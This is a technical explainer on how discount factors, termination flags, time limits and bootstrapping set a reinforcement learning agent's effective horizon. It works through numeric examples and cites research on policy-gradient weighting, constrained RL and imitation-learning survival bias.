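# How Termination, Truncation and Bootstrapping Choices Set a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Effective Horizon

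## Returns, value estimates and three senses of "horizon"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. When the agent acts on its environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a conversation with a user, the environment changes and the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The reward for a good action often arrives late. A chess sacrifice may lead to a reward twenty moves later, and the learning algorithm has to work out which move deserves the credit. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) name the long delay between actions and their effect on reward as a key source of difficulty in reinforcement learning.

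An agent can learn that an action has delayed effects only if the training signal connects the action to those effects. Four choices determine these connections: the discount factor, which shrinks delayed rewards; the flag that marks an episode as over; the treatment of time limits; and the method of estimating how good an action was. Together they set the agent's effective horizon, the number of steps after an action during which its consequences can still change what the agent learns to do.

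### States, rewards and returns

*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes a loop of discrete steps. At each step the agent observes the state *s* (the current situation of the environment), picks an action *a*, and receives a reward *r* and a new state *s′*. It picks actions according to a policy, π, which in most modern systems assigns a probability to every available action in every state. The agent is told the immediate reward for its action but not which action would have been best in the long run, whereas in supervised learning each training example comes with the right answer.

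An episode is one run of the loop from a starting state to an end. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor to OpenAI Gym, long the field's standard software interface. In that library, calling `reset` puts the environment into an initial state and begins an episode, and each call to `step` carries out one action.

The quantity the agent should make large is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onwards. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview that shares its title with the older survey, defines the return from step *t* as

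Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

and so on to the end of the episode. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. With γ = 1 all rewards count equally, and with γ = 0 only the immediate one counts, a case for which Murphy uses the word "myopic".

The return can also be written recursively as Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, the reward from this step plus the discounted return from the next step. This identity allows an algorithm to stop collecting rewards early and estimate the rest of the return.

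### Value estimates and bootstrapping

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state *s* if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the policy. The agent has to learn an estimate of these functions, usually with a neural network, and the learned estimate is called the critic.

One way to train a critic is to play each episode to its end, add up the rewards that actually came, and move V(s) towards that sum. This is the Monte Carlo method. It has to wait for the end of the episode, and its sums are noisy because each contains many random rewards. The alternative is to look at a single step and move V(s) towards the one-step target

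r + γV(s′)

by the rule V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)], where η is a small step size. Suppose the critic puts the current state at 5 and the next at 6, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The step went 1.4 better than the critic predicted, and with η = 0.1 the estimate rises from 5 to 5.14.

This is called bootstrapping. The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook describes it as updating estimates partly from other learned estimates, without waiting for the final outcome. The update combines one observed reward with an existing estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Any error in that existing estimate carries over into the new one.

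An example in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* shows that a one-step method can still learn about rewards several steps away. Three squares lie in a row with an exit at each end. Reaching one exit, the goal, gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The agent learns Q values with γ = 0.9 and η = 1, starting from zero, and uses the value of the best next action where the formula above has V(s′). In the first episode, only the final move, from the square beside the goal, earns a reward, so its estimate becomes 1 and all others stay at 0. In the second episode, the agent steps from the middle square to the square beside the goal. The reward is 0, but the next square now has a value of 1, so the estimate for that step becomes 0.9. In the third episode, the estimate for the move from the far square becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The estimate spreads back one square per episode, although each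 update uses only one real reward.

Between these two methods lie the *n*-step targets, which add up *n* observed rewards before the critic's estimate takes over:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

Setting *n* to 1 gives the one-step target. When the *n* steps reach the end of the episode, the target contains no value estimate and is the Monte Carlo sum.

### How an action gets credit

The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Policy gradient methods use it to adjust the policy directly. After the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ by

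θ ← θ + η · Â · ∇log π(a | s)

Here ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely, and Â is an estimate of the action's advantage. Schulman and colleagues note that the update term points towards a higher probability for the action if and only if the advantage is positive.

An agent has two actions and a single parameter θ, and it chooses the first action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, this probability is 50% and the gradient term for the first action is 0.5. If the agent takes the first action, the advantage estimate is +0.4 and the step size η is 1, then θ moves to 0.2 and the probability rises to 55%. With an estimate of −0.4, the probability would fall to 45% instead.

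Apart from Â, the formula has no place for what the action led to. An action therefore gets credit only for what its advantage estimate contains, and a consequence that is missing from the estimate has the same effect on the update as a consequence that never occurred. The simplest estimate is the one-step error from the critic's own training, r + γV(s′) − V(s), in which later rewards can appear only by way of V(s′). Schulman and colleagues show that this estimate is correct on average when the critic is exact and generally biased when it is not. (Their own method, generalized advantage estimation, blends estimates that use longer and shorter runs of observed reward.)

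They also decompose the advantage by delay. Let χ(l) be the reward the agent expects *l* steps from now given that it takes this action, minus the reward it expects at that step on average under its policy. The advantage is then χ(0) + γχ(1) + γ²χ(2) + …. An action has late consequences when χ(l) differs from zero at large *l*, and the practical question is whether Â includes those late terms.

### Three things "horizon" can mean

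People use "horizon" for at least three different things here, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The horizon of the objective is how far ahead rewards count in the quantity that training is meant to maximize. A designer can set it with a fixed number of steps or with a discount factor γ, whose reach is usually approximated as 1/(1 − γ) steps. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, points out that a known endpoint keeps the sum of rewards finite without discounting, which would give early rewards more weight. The choice of horizon can change which action is best. Kaelbling and colleagues give an environment with three possible opening moves. If only the next five steps count, the moves are worth 6, 0 and 0. With no cut-off and γ = 0.9, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly the best. Lowering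 γ to 0.2 makes the first best again. The third is best when judged by average reward per step over an unlimited future.

The horizon of the sampled evidence is the number of steps of observed reward that enter an update before an estimate replaces the rest. It is 1 for a one-step target, *n* for an *n*-step target, and the number of steps left in the episode for a Monte Carlo target.

The horizon of the behaviour is how far ahead the trained policy acts as if outcomes matter. No setting in the code fixes it directly, so one has to determine it by observing what the agent does.

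In the row of three squares, the three horizons differ. The objective has no cut-off, since γ = 0.9 leaves some weight on a reward at any distance. The evidence is one step long throughout. The behaviour starts out with a shorter horizon than the objective allows, and this horizon grows with training even though the settings stay the same. After one episode the agent prefers the right direction only from the square beside the goal, after two episodes from the middle square as well, and after three from every square. By the end of the second episode, the agent is therefore already looking further ahead than the "one-step" setting in its configuration might suggest.

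Cutting off the objective and cutting off the evidence can each cause harm in different ways. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) construct small tasks for agents that learn from a fixed log of experience, split into segments of length H. In one task, a greedy action earns a reward of 1 at each of H + 1 steps and a patient action earns 0, but even one greedy choice incurs a penalty of M after the segment ends. With H = 4 and M = 20, an always-greedy agent scores 5 on the shortened objective and −15 on the real one, while a patient agent scores 0 on both, so a learner that correctly optimizes the shortened objective learns the wrong policy.

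Another of their tasks opens with a choice between two actions that decides whether the final reward is 1 or 0. The learner receives only segments that begin after the choice and end before the reward, and these are identical whichever action came first. No algorithm restricted to these segments can be guaranteed to pick the better action, even with unlimited data.

Both results follow almost directly from where the decisive reward is hidden, and the learner in both tasks lacks a sound value estimate to use at the end of a segment. A critic that had learned from the later stretch could pass the difference in reward back to the earlier choice, as happened in the row of squares, provided that the agent's choice can be identified from the states in between. The two tasks are therefore better evidence against ignoring later rewards than against estimating them by bootstrapping.

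Other papers use "horizon" differently. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), which makes an empirical case for shorter horizons, treats the "value horizon" and the "policy horizon" as independent axes. In its terms, *n*-step targets reduce the value horizon, because a longer run of observed rewards leaves fewer bootstrapped steps between an action and its result, although they lengthen the horizon of the sampled evidence. "Effective horizon" also has a second meaning. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use it for a property of the task, roughly how many steps of lookahead search an algorithm needs to identify the next optimal action when it uses random play to score the states at the end of the search.

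### The pay-now example

A very small task is enough to compare the settings. At some step, the agent can accept a reward of −1 to receive a reward of 2 exactly *k* steps later. All other rewards are 0. The state records whether the agent accepted, so a critic can in principle assign the two cases different values.

Without discounting, paying has a return of 1 and declining has a return of 0, whatever *k* is. If the untrained agent pays half the time, its average return is 0.5 and the advantage of paying is +0.5. Split by delay, that advantage has two non-zero parts: −0.5 at the moment of payment and +1 at a delay of *k* steps. An update that includes both parts in full makes paying more likely, but if the later part is missing, only the −0.5 remains and the same update rule makes paying less likely.

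Whether an agent can learn to accept a loss of 1 now for a reward of 2 later depends on the delay, *k*. The horizon of the objective determines whether the reward outweighs the loss at that delay. The horizon of the sampled evidence determines whether the update contains the reward itself or only a critic's estimate of it. The horizon of the behaviour is the largest *k* at which the trained agent accepts the loss.

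## Discounting: how fast later rewards lose weight

The discount factor γ sets the objective's horizon by shrinking the weight of later rewards. A reward *k* steps away has weight γᵏ, which for any γ between 0 and 1 gets smaller with every step but never reaches zero, so the objective has no cutoff step. People describe γ = 0.99 as "a horizon of 100 steps" because the weights add up to 100.

### The sum of the weights

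Let S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …. Everything after the leading 1 is γ times the same series, so S = 1 + γS, which gives

S = 1/(1 − γ)

The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 10 for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, an agent's horizon is 100 steps long in the sense that a reward of 1 at every step forever gives the same return as 100 undiscounted rewards of 1 followed by nothing.

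With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the formula 1/(1 − γ) gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, but rewards beyond that horizon still count. The first 100 steps hold 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of the total weight, and later steps hold the other 37%. A single reward 100 steps away has 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 300 steps away has 5%. The formula describes how quickly the weights fall, much as a half-life describes how quickly a radioactive material decays.

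### The break-even delay

In the pay-now example, where a cost of 1 now brings a reward of 2 after *k* steps, paying has a discounted return of −1 + 2γᵏ and declining has a return of 0. Paying is worthwhile when 2γᵏ exceeds 1, that is, when

k < ln 2 / ln(1/γ)

At γ = 0.9 the longest worthwhile delay is 6 steps, because 2 × 0.9⁶ is 1.06 and 2 × 0.9⁷ is 0.96. All of these break-even delays are shorter than 1/(1 − γ), but only because the later reward is so small. For a later reward of R, the condition becomes k < ln R / ln(1/γ), and the delays grow:

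| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Longest delay, reward 2 | Longest delay, reward 20 | Longest delay, reward 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 68 | 298 | 756 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 692 | 2,994 | 7,597 |

Accepting a loss of 1 now is worthwhile if it brings a reward larger than 1/γᵏ after *k* steps. Even at γ = 0.9, a reward of 38,000 justifies a wait of 100 steps. Each tenfold increase in the reward extends the longest worthwhile delay by the same number of steps, about 22 at γ = 0.9 and 229 at γ = 0.99. For any γ above zero and any delay, some finite reward is large enough, so a discount factor limits how far ahead an agent should look only if rewards are also limited.

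### What a limit on reward adds

Suppose no reward is larger than R_max in either direction. Then all rewards from step *k* onwards, taken together, can add or subtract at most

R_max γᵏ / (1 − γ)

because their weights are γᵏ, γᵏ⁺¹ and so on, and these sum to γᵏ times the series above. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, everything from step 100 on is worth at most 36.6, everything from step 500 on at most 0.66, and everything from step 1,000 on at most 0.0043.

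Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) use this bound in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*. They train the critics of simulated robots on observed returns, but some of the simulators cut episodes off at an arbitrary step. They therefore let an episode run past its usual limit until the bound on the missing rewards falls below a chosen tolerance τ. This requires ln(τ(1 − γ)/R_max) / ln γ extra steps. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and τ = 0.01, that is 917 steps, about nine times the nominal horizon.

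The bound also limits what an agent can gain by planning far ahead. If two plans earn the same rewards before step *k*, their returns differ by at most twice the bound, since one could earn R_max at every later step and the other −R_max. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this maximum difference falls below 1 at step 528, so an agent that maximizes the discounted return will never give up a reward of 1 now for consequences that begin 528 or more steps later. With γ = 0.9, the same is true from step 29.

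These limits are much longer than the 68 and 6 steps in the pay-now example because they allow for lasting consequences. A one-off difference of 2 in reward stops mattering fairly soon as it moves further into the future, but the same difference repeated at every later step adds up. So even with γ and R_max fixed, how far ahead consequences can change a choice depends on whether the task offers one-off rewards or permanent advantages.

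### Goal, chance of ending, or tuning device

Papers use γ for different purposes, and the purpose matters when inferring an agent's aims from its settings. Sometimes γ is part of the goal because the designer prefers a reward now to the same reward later. In that case, an agent that passes up a distant reward is behaving as intended.

In other cases γ is the probability that the task continues after each step, whatever the agent does. A reward *k* steps away then arrives with probability γᵏ, so the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted sum, and the task lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. For example, if the task has a 10% chance of ending at each step (γ = 0.9), a reward of 2 that lies seven steps ahead arrives only 48% of the time and is worth 0.96 on average. An agent that maximizes the expected undiscounted total should therefore refuse to accept an immediate penalty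 of 1 to pursue that reward, even though refusing looks short-sighted.

Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, extend this equivalence from a constant chance of ending to other distributions of episode length. Their motivating case is an online platform whose users leave after an unpredictable number of rounds. The weight on the reward at step *h* is the probability that the episode lasts at least *h* steps. A fixed length gives full weight up to the last step and none afterwards, while a constant chance of ending gives powers of γ. The equivalence holds only if the agent's actions do not affect the episode's length and the agent does not know that length in advance. When the chance of ending varies from state to state, the discount must vary with it.

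Most often, though, γ is a tuning parameter. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche et al., 2020) distinguishes the discount factors in the objective, the policy update and the critic. Practitioners usually judge their agents by undiscounted reward, which sets the objective's discount factor to 1, but train the critic with a lower one because the agents then score better.

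An agent trained this way can make choices that lower the score its designers use to judge it. In the pay-now example with a delay of 100 steps, accepting a reward of −1 now for +2 later raises the undiscounted score by 1. A critic with γ = 0.99 estimates the value of the same choice as −1 + 2 × 0.366 = −0.27, so training pushes the agent to decline. The agent's short horizon is then a side effect of a discount factor chosen for other reasons.

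### Why a lower γ can help when data are scarce

Distant rewards are harder to estimate, and a lower γ reduces their influence. If each reward has independent random noise with variance σ², the discounted sum has variance σ²/(1 − γ²). This is about 50σ² at γ = 0.99 and 5.3σ² at γ = 0.9. Lowering γ introduces a systematic error because the agent estimates the wrong quantity, but when data is scarce, the reduction in noise can outweigh this error.

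When an agent plans with an exact model of where each action leads and what it earns, shortening the planning horizon cannot improve the plan and may make it worse. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, work out which properties of the rewards and transitions keep the loss from a shorter horizon small. But when the agent has to estimate its model from data, planning with a shorter horizon can yield a better policy than planning with the true horizon, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They explain this with learning theory, treating the horizon as a control on complexity. A longer horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from, so it may choose one that looks best only because of errors in the model.

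*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) makes this idea exact for critics that learn from one-step targets. Regularization methods limit how much a learned function fits noise, often by penalizing large numbers. Suppose the task calls for a discount factor γₑ, but the critic trains with a lower γ. The paper proves that the critic would go through exactly the same sequence of parameters if it trained with γₑ and three other changes: a penalty λV(s)² on its value estimates with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ), rewards multiplied by γₑ/γ, and a step size multiplied by γ/γₑ.

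The earlier one-step example, with state values of 5 and 6 and a reward of 1, confirms this. At γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the estimate rose by 0.14. With γₑ = 0.99, the penalty has λ = 0.05, the reward becomes 1.1 and the step size becomes 0.0909. The penalty subtracts 2λ × 5 = 0.5 before scaling by the step size, so the estimate changes by 0.0909 × (1.1 + 0.99 × 6 − 5 − 0.5), which is again 0.14.

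Amit and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks on a four-by-four grid and had a critic estimate values for γₑ = 0.99. A lower γ cut the error substantially when the critic had few recorded episodes. It helped more when the data covered the states evenly, which fits the theory, because the implied penalty applies to a state only as often as that state appears in the data. It also helped in slow-moving tasks, where a short record represents the whole task poorly. An ordinary penalty on the critic's parameters did about as well as a lower γ in these grids, so a designer who wants only the statistical benefit may not need to shorten the horizon.

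Because of this equivalence, the discount factor in a configuration file can overstate a critic's horizon. A critic that stores a separate value for each state and trains with γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 0.05 on squared values ranks the states just as a critic with γ = 0.9 would without the penalty. Only the overall scale of the values differs. The critic's horizon is therefore 10 steps, rather than the 100 implied by the γ in the file.

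Noise is probably only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues replaced the discounted critic with one that predicts the undiscounted reward over the next H steps, to vary the horizon without also scaling down the noise at each step. Moderate values of H usually worked best. When they made the same network learn the predictions for all 1,024 horizons together, the advantage of a smaller H disappeared. They conclude that long-horizon values are harder for a network to represent, as well as being noisier.

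### The discount that policy gradient code leaves out

So far the discounted objective has served as a description of what training maximizes. For policy gradient methods the description is not quite right. The discounted objective J is the expected return from the start of the episode, and its gradient is

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The discount factor enters this formula twice. Inside the advantage A, it shrinks the rewards that follow an action. The factor γᵗ in front shrinks the whole update for an action taken at step *t*, because the rewards that follow a late action are far from the start of the episode. Standard implementations keep the discount inside the advantage but omit γᵗ, so they give early and late steps in the buffer equal weight. Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, pointed out that this factor was missing from a family of published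 algorithms whose designers had claimed unbiased gradient estimates.

Omitting the extra factor γ^t doesn't change the horizon of an individual decision. Suppose the pay-now offer arrives at step 500 and γ is 0.99. With or without the factor, the advantage of paying is positive up to a delay of 68 steps. But the factor makes the update only 0.0066 times as large as it would be at the start of the episode, so the agent would learn almost nothing about late offers. The usual code, which omits the factor, makes a full-sized update at step 500. Thomas, who derived corrected algorithms, recommends them only where maximizing the discounted objective is absolutely critical, because they discard most of what happens late in an episode.

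Omitting the factor causes problems when a policy uses the same parameters in many states. In an example by Thomas, the state moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 whatever the agent does, and the agent should pick an action equal to the current state. Its policy has a single parameter, so it must use the same average action everywhere. Without discounting, the best compromise is 0.5. Discounting gives early states more weight, so the best compromise falls to about 0.45 at γ = 0.995 and about 0.01 at γ = 0.5. The corrected algorithms reached these lower values, while the usual ones stayed near 0.5 at every γ. Thomas argues that the usual update is closer to maximizing average reward per step, and proves that it follows that objective's gradient under certain conditions, such as when the policy doesn't affect which states occur. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent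 Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, adopt this interpretation and note that their own method also omits the factor.

If the policy does influence the states, the usual update may not be the gradient of any objective. Nota and Thomas (2019) prove this in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* with a task of two decisions. The agent first chooses whether to continue or stop, and continues with probability p₁. If it continues, it has probability p₂ of choosing an action that earns a reward of 1. Each probability has its own parameter. When both probabilities are 50%, the undiscounted gradient is 1/8 for each parameter and the discounted gradient is γ/8 for each. The usual update is a mixture of the two, with γ/8 for the first parameter and 1/8 for the second. For any smooth function, changing the first parameter must affect the slope in the second at the same rate as changing the second affects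 the slope in the first. Here those rates are 1/16 and γ/16, so for γ below 1 no function has this update as its gradient.

Nota and Thomas also construct a task in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. One parameter controls the choice between two actions, A and B, in every state, and γ is 0. Action A earns 1 at the first step, loses 2 at the next and leads to a final reward of 100. Action B earns −1, then 2, then −100. Always choosing A is best by the discounted measure, which counts only the first reward, and by the undiscounted one, which totals 99 for A and −99 for B. The usual update gives the first two decisions equal weight, so the immediate difference of 4 in B's favor at the second step outweighs the difference of 2 in A's favor at the first, and the agent converges on always choosing B. Setting γ = 0 keeps the arithmetic short, and Nota and Thomas note that similar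 examples exist for γ = 0.99 and above in longer tasks.

Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all eight leave out the factor, though only one of the accompanying papers says so. Their October 2026 revision is more careful about what follows from their theorem, which covers the plain update summed over an episode, with exact values and fresh data from the current policy. The theorem does not by itself establish what complete algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) do, because PPO improves a substitute objective on a fixed batch of data and so does follow a gradient within each batch.

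Later research has mostly focused on why the uncorrected update does so well in practice. Zhang and colleagues compared PPO with a corrected version on 12 combinations of simulated robot and discount factor. The uncorrected version scored higher in 8 of them, even though the score was the discounted return that the correction is supposed to maximize. They attribute this mainly to the late steps, which help the network learn useful features. To test this explanation, they reversed the sign of the reward late in the episode, where it barely affects the discounted score. The corrected version then won by a large margin in 10 of 12 cases. Ignoring the γᵗ factor evidently works well when late situations resemble early ones, and poorly otherwise. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) offers a compromise, which is to average γᵗ over all the times at which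 a state appears, so that a state common early on keeps its weight when it appears late.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, prove that the uncorrected update reaches the best possible discounted return if the policy has separate parameters for every state, episodes can start in any state, and the updates are exact. The best action in a state does not depend on how much weight that state receives, so the wrong weights change only the speed of learning, and sometimes increase it. The result does not cover the bad example above, which depends on states sharing a parameter. Neural networks also share parameters between states, and for them Wang and colleagues prove only that the gap between the uncorrected update and the correct one, once both are rescaled to average over states, shrinks at least in proportion to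 1 − γ.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) compares the update with the undiscounted gradient. The two differ by a term that measures how a change in policy alters which states the agent visits, and this term is also at most proportional to 1 − γ. In the two-decision task, this term is (1 − γ)/8. Nota proves that if γ rises towards 1 at a suitable rate during training, the agent converges to a point where the undiscounted gradient is zero.

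At a fixed γ the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the constant multiplying 1 − γ grows with the length of the episode and the size of the rewards. In the pay-now example with a delay of 100 steps, setting γ = 0.99 makes 1 − γ only 0.01, yet the update still pushes the agent to decline an offer worth 1 without discounting. At γ = 0.999 the discounted value of paying is 0.81, and the update correctly pushes the agent to accept.

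## Termination: declaring that the future is worth nothing

A termination flag removes all later rewards at once, which no discount factor above zero can do. When an episode ends because the task is over, such as when a robot falls or a game is won, no further reward can arrive, so the value of the final state is zero by definition. The learning code must set this value to zero explicitly, because the critic network outputs some number for any state, including a final one.

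### The mask in the target

The code multiplies the critic's estimate by a switch, or mask:

r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′)

Here "terminated" is 1 if the step ended the episode and 0 otherwise. In the earlier one-step example, the target was 6.4 and the estimate rose from 5 to 5.14. If that step had terminated the episode, the target would be just the reward of 1, and the estimate would fall from 5 to 4.6. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, gives the same formula for methods that learn Q values and notes that published pseudocode often omits the terminal case.

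The mask works at any discount factor. Suppose a termination flag falls between the payment and the reward in the pay-now example. The target for paying then contains the −1 and has no route to the +2, even with γ = 1 and a perfect critic, because the mask multiplies the critic's estimate by zero. This is correct if the task really ends there. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, an agent loses nothing by crossing it on a path that would lead to a crash a moment later. (An episode that a training time limit merely cuts short should keep its bootstrapped value.)

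### Termination as a discount of zero

The product γ(1 − terminated) equals γ on ordinary steps and 0 on final ones, so a termination flag is equivalent to a discount of zero on a single transition. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, generalizes this by making the discount a function γ(s, a, s′) of the state, the action and the next state. A later reward's weight is then the product of the discounts on all the transitions before it. A constant discount gives powers of γ, and a discount of zero on one transition gives every reward after that transition a weight of zero.

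White's simplest example is a chain of three states in which every step has a reward of -1 and moving right from the third state finishes the task. The textbook treatment adds an absorbing state, where the agent stays forever and the reward is always 0, so the software has to reset the agent to the start explicitly. White instead makes the final move lead back to the first state, with a discount of 0 on that transition. This gives the same returns without an absorbing state.

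The discount of 0 has to belong to the transition, not the state. If every transition into the first state had a discount of 0, moving left from the middle state would also count as finishing. That move would be worth −1, while moving right would be worth −2 because the exit is two steps away. An agent that maximized these values would go left and never reach the exit.

The scheme also allows discounts between the two extremes. For example, an "option" is a sub-policy that stops with probability β(s′) on reaching state s′. White shows that this stopping rule is equivalent to a discount of 1 − β(s′).

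In another example, a taxi on a grid fetches a passenger and drives to a destination. Each step gives a reward of −1, and each turn adds a small penalty that doubles with a passenger aboard. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi learned to minimize its turns on the way to the passenger, then had to make more of them afterwards, for a total reward of −8. A discount of 0.1 counted a tenth of the later penalties, which was enough for the taxi to learn a better route, with a total of −7.7. When White applied the zero discount to the state of being at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, rather than to the pickup itself, the taxi kept leaving that point and coming back, because each return cut off the penalties of the delivery.

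TensorFlow Agents, a Google library, uses this representation directly, so each environment step returns a discount factor instead of a flag. The Farama Foundation considered the same design for Gym and rejected it, partly because old code would have kept running without anyone noticing the change.

### Shortening the horizon by degrees

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use intermediate discounts to keep an agent within limits. The environment reports how far each step violates a limit, such as a maximum force on a joint, as a number c that is 0 when there is no violation. The algorithm turns this into a continuation factor

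α = exp(−λc)

and uses the target α[r + γV(s′)], where λ sets the severity. Both the discount and the current reward shrink by the factor α. This differs slightly from the ordinary mask, which leaves the reward on the final step intact.

With λ = 0.2, a violation of size 1 gives α = 0.82. A single such violation reduces the reward at that step and all later rewards by 18%. If the violation recurs at every step, the discount drops from 0.99 to 0.81 and the nominal horizon from 100 steps to about 5. A persistent violation of 0.1 would reduce the horizon to about 34 steps.

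The factor α can be read as the probability that the task continues. This extends the earlier interpretation of γ by letting the chance of ending depend on what the agent does. Under this reading, the method maximizes reward subject to a minimum probability of surviving until a randomly chosen step. In virtual termination, one of the two versions Milosevic and colleagues develop, the simulation continues after a "failure", but later rewards no longer count.

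They tested virtual termination on simulated humanoids, with limits on walking speed, ground force, joint torque and muscle use. On the most complex humanoid, which has 90 muscles, they compared it with an established method that adjusts the penalty for effort during training. They scored both by the share of the gait cycle that fell within one standard deviation of human movement. The best scores were close, at 62.9% and 64.6%, but virtual termination reached its best after 21 million steps and the established method after 90 million. Each result averages only three training runs.

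A shorter horizon discourages violations but neither forbids them nor caps their total. Once α is close to zero, making a violation worse hardly changes the target. Milosevic and colleagues give a two-state example in which the survival probability stays fixed while the expected total of violations grows without limit. On Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark whose tasks set a budget for total violations, their methods had substantially fewer violations than unconstrained training. On one task, in which a car must reach buttons, the fixed-λ variant they examined either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward.

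### Zero is not neutral

Termination sets the value of the future to zero, so an agent learns to avoid it when continuing is worth more than zero and to seek it when continuing is worth less. At γ = 0.99, a reward of +1 per step makes surviving forever worth 100, so an agent can forfeit up to 100 by ending the episode. With a reward of −1 per step, continuing forever is worth −100, and ending at once is the best available result. The designer has not assigned any reward to the ending itself in either case.

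In a task that never ends, adding a constant *b* to every reward raises the value of every state by b/(1 − γ) and does not change which actions are best. When episodes can end, the value of continuing forever still rises by this amount, but the terminal state's value stays at zero. Suppose an exit gives a single reward of 10 and the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for every step survived. Staying forever is worth 20 at γ = 0.99, so the agent should avoid the exit, but only 2 at γ = 0.9, so it should leave.

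The same effect appears when the horizon shrinks gradually. If every step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, a single violation with α = 0.82 improves the agent's return from −100 to −82, so the intended punishment becomes a reward. Milosevic and colleagues assume in their theory that rewards are never negative. On Safety Gymnasium, where rewards can be negative, they add a fixed positive amount to each one during training. They also prove that such a constant acts as a direct incentive to survive. In the walking experiments, the reward was 1 minus effort, and the 1 already provided this incentive.

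A termination flag can therefore reveal a lot about a task to an agent that never sees the task's own reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) trained agents purely on curiosity, a reward for reaching situations that a learned model predicts badly. The paper points out that a reward of +1 for each step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in the Atari game Breakout, where the player scores by keeping a ball in play. A curiosity-trained agent that receives the termination flag might thus play well for reasons unrelated to curiosity.

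### Survival and quitting bias in imitation learning

The sign of the reward is easiest to overlook when a learned model supplies the reward. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D(s, a) that an action came from an expert rather than the agent, and the agent earns more reward for actions with a higher D. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov et al., 2018) showed that the first biases agents towards prolonging the episode and the second towards ending it early, because the standard methods implicitly assigned zero reward to everything after the episode ended.

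Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A rival policy steps back once from the second state to the first, so it needs four moves instead of two. A fully trained discriminator gives the move from the first state to the second D = 1/2, since it makes up half of each policy's moves. The move to the goal gets D = 2/3, since it makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the rival's. The backward move gets D = 0 because the expert never makes it.

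These moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0 under the positive formula. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 1.78 and the detour returns 2.44. The discriminator correctly classifies the backward move as non-expert, but the agent still gains from it because it can then collect the reward for the opening move again. With these rewards, the expert's route returns more than the detour only if γ is below about 0.73.

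Kostrikov and colleagues also trained an agent with a discriminator that had learned nothing and output 0.5 for every action, so the reward was a constant 0.69 per step. The agent controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot in a task that rewards staying upright. Without any demonstrations, it reached an episode reward of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and outperformed an agent that copied the demonstrations by supervised learning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned from the expert.

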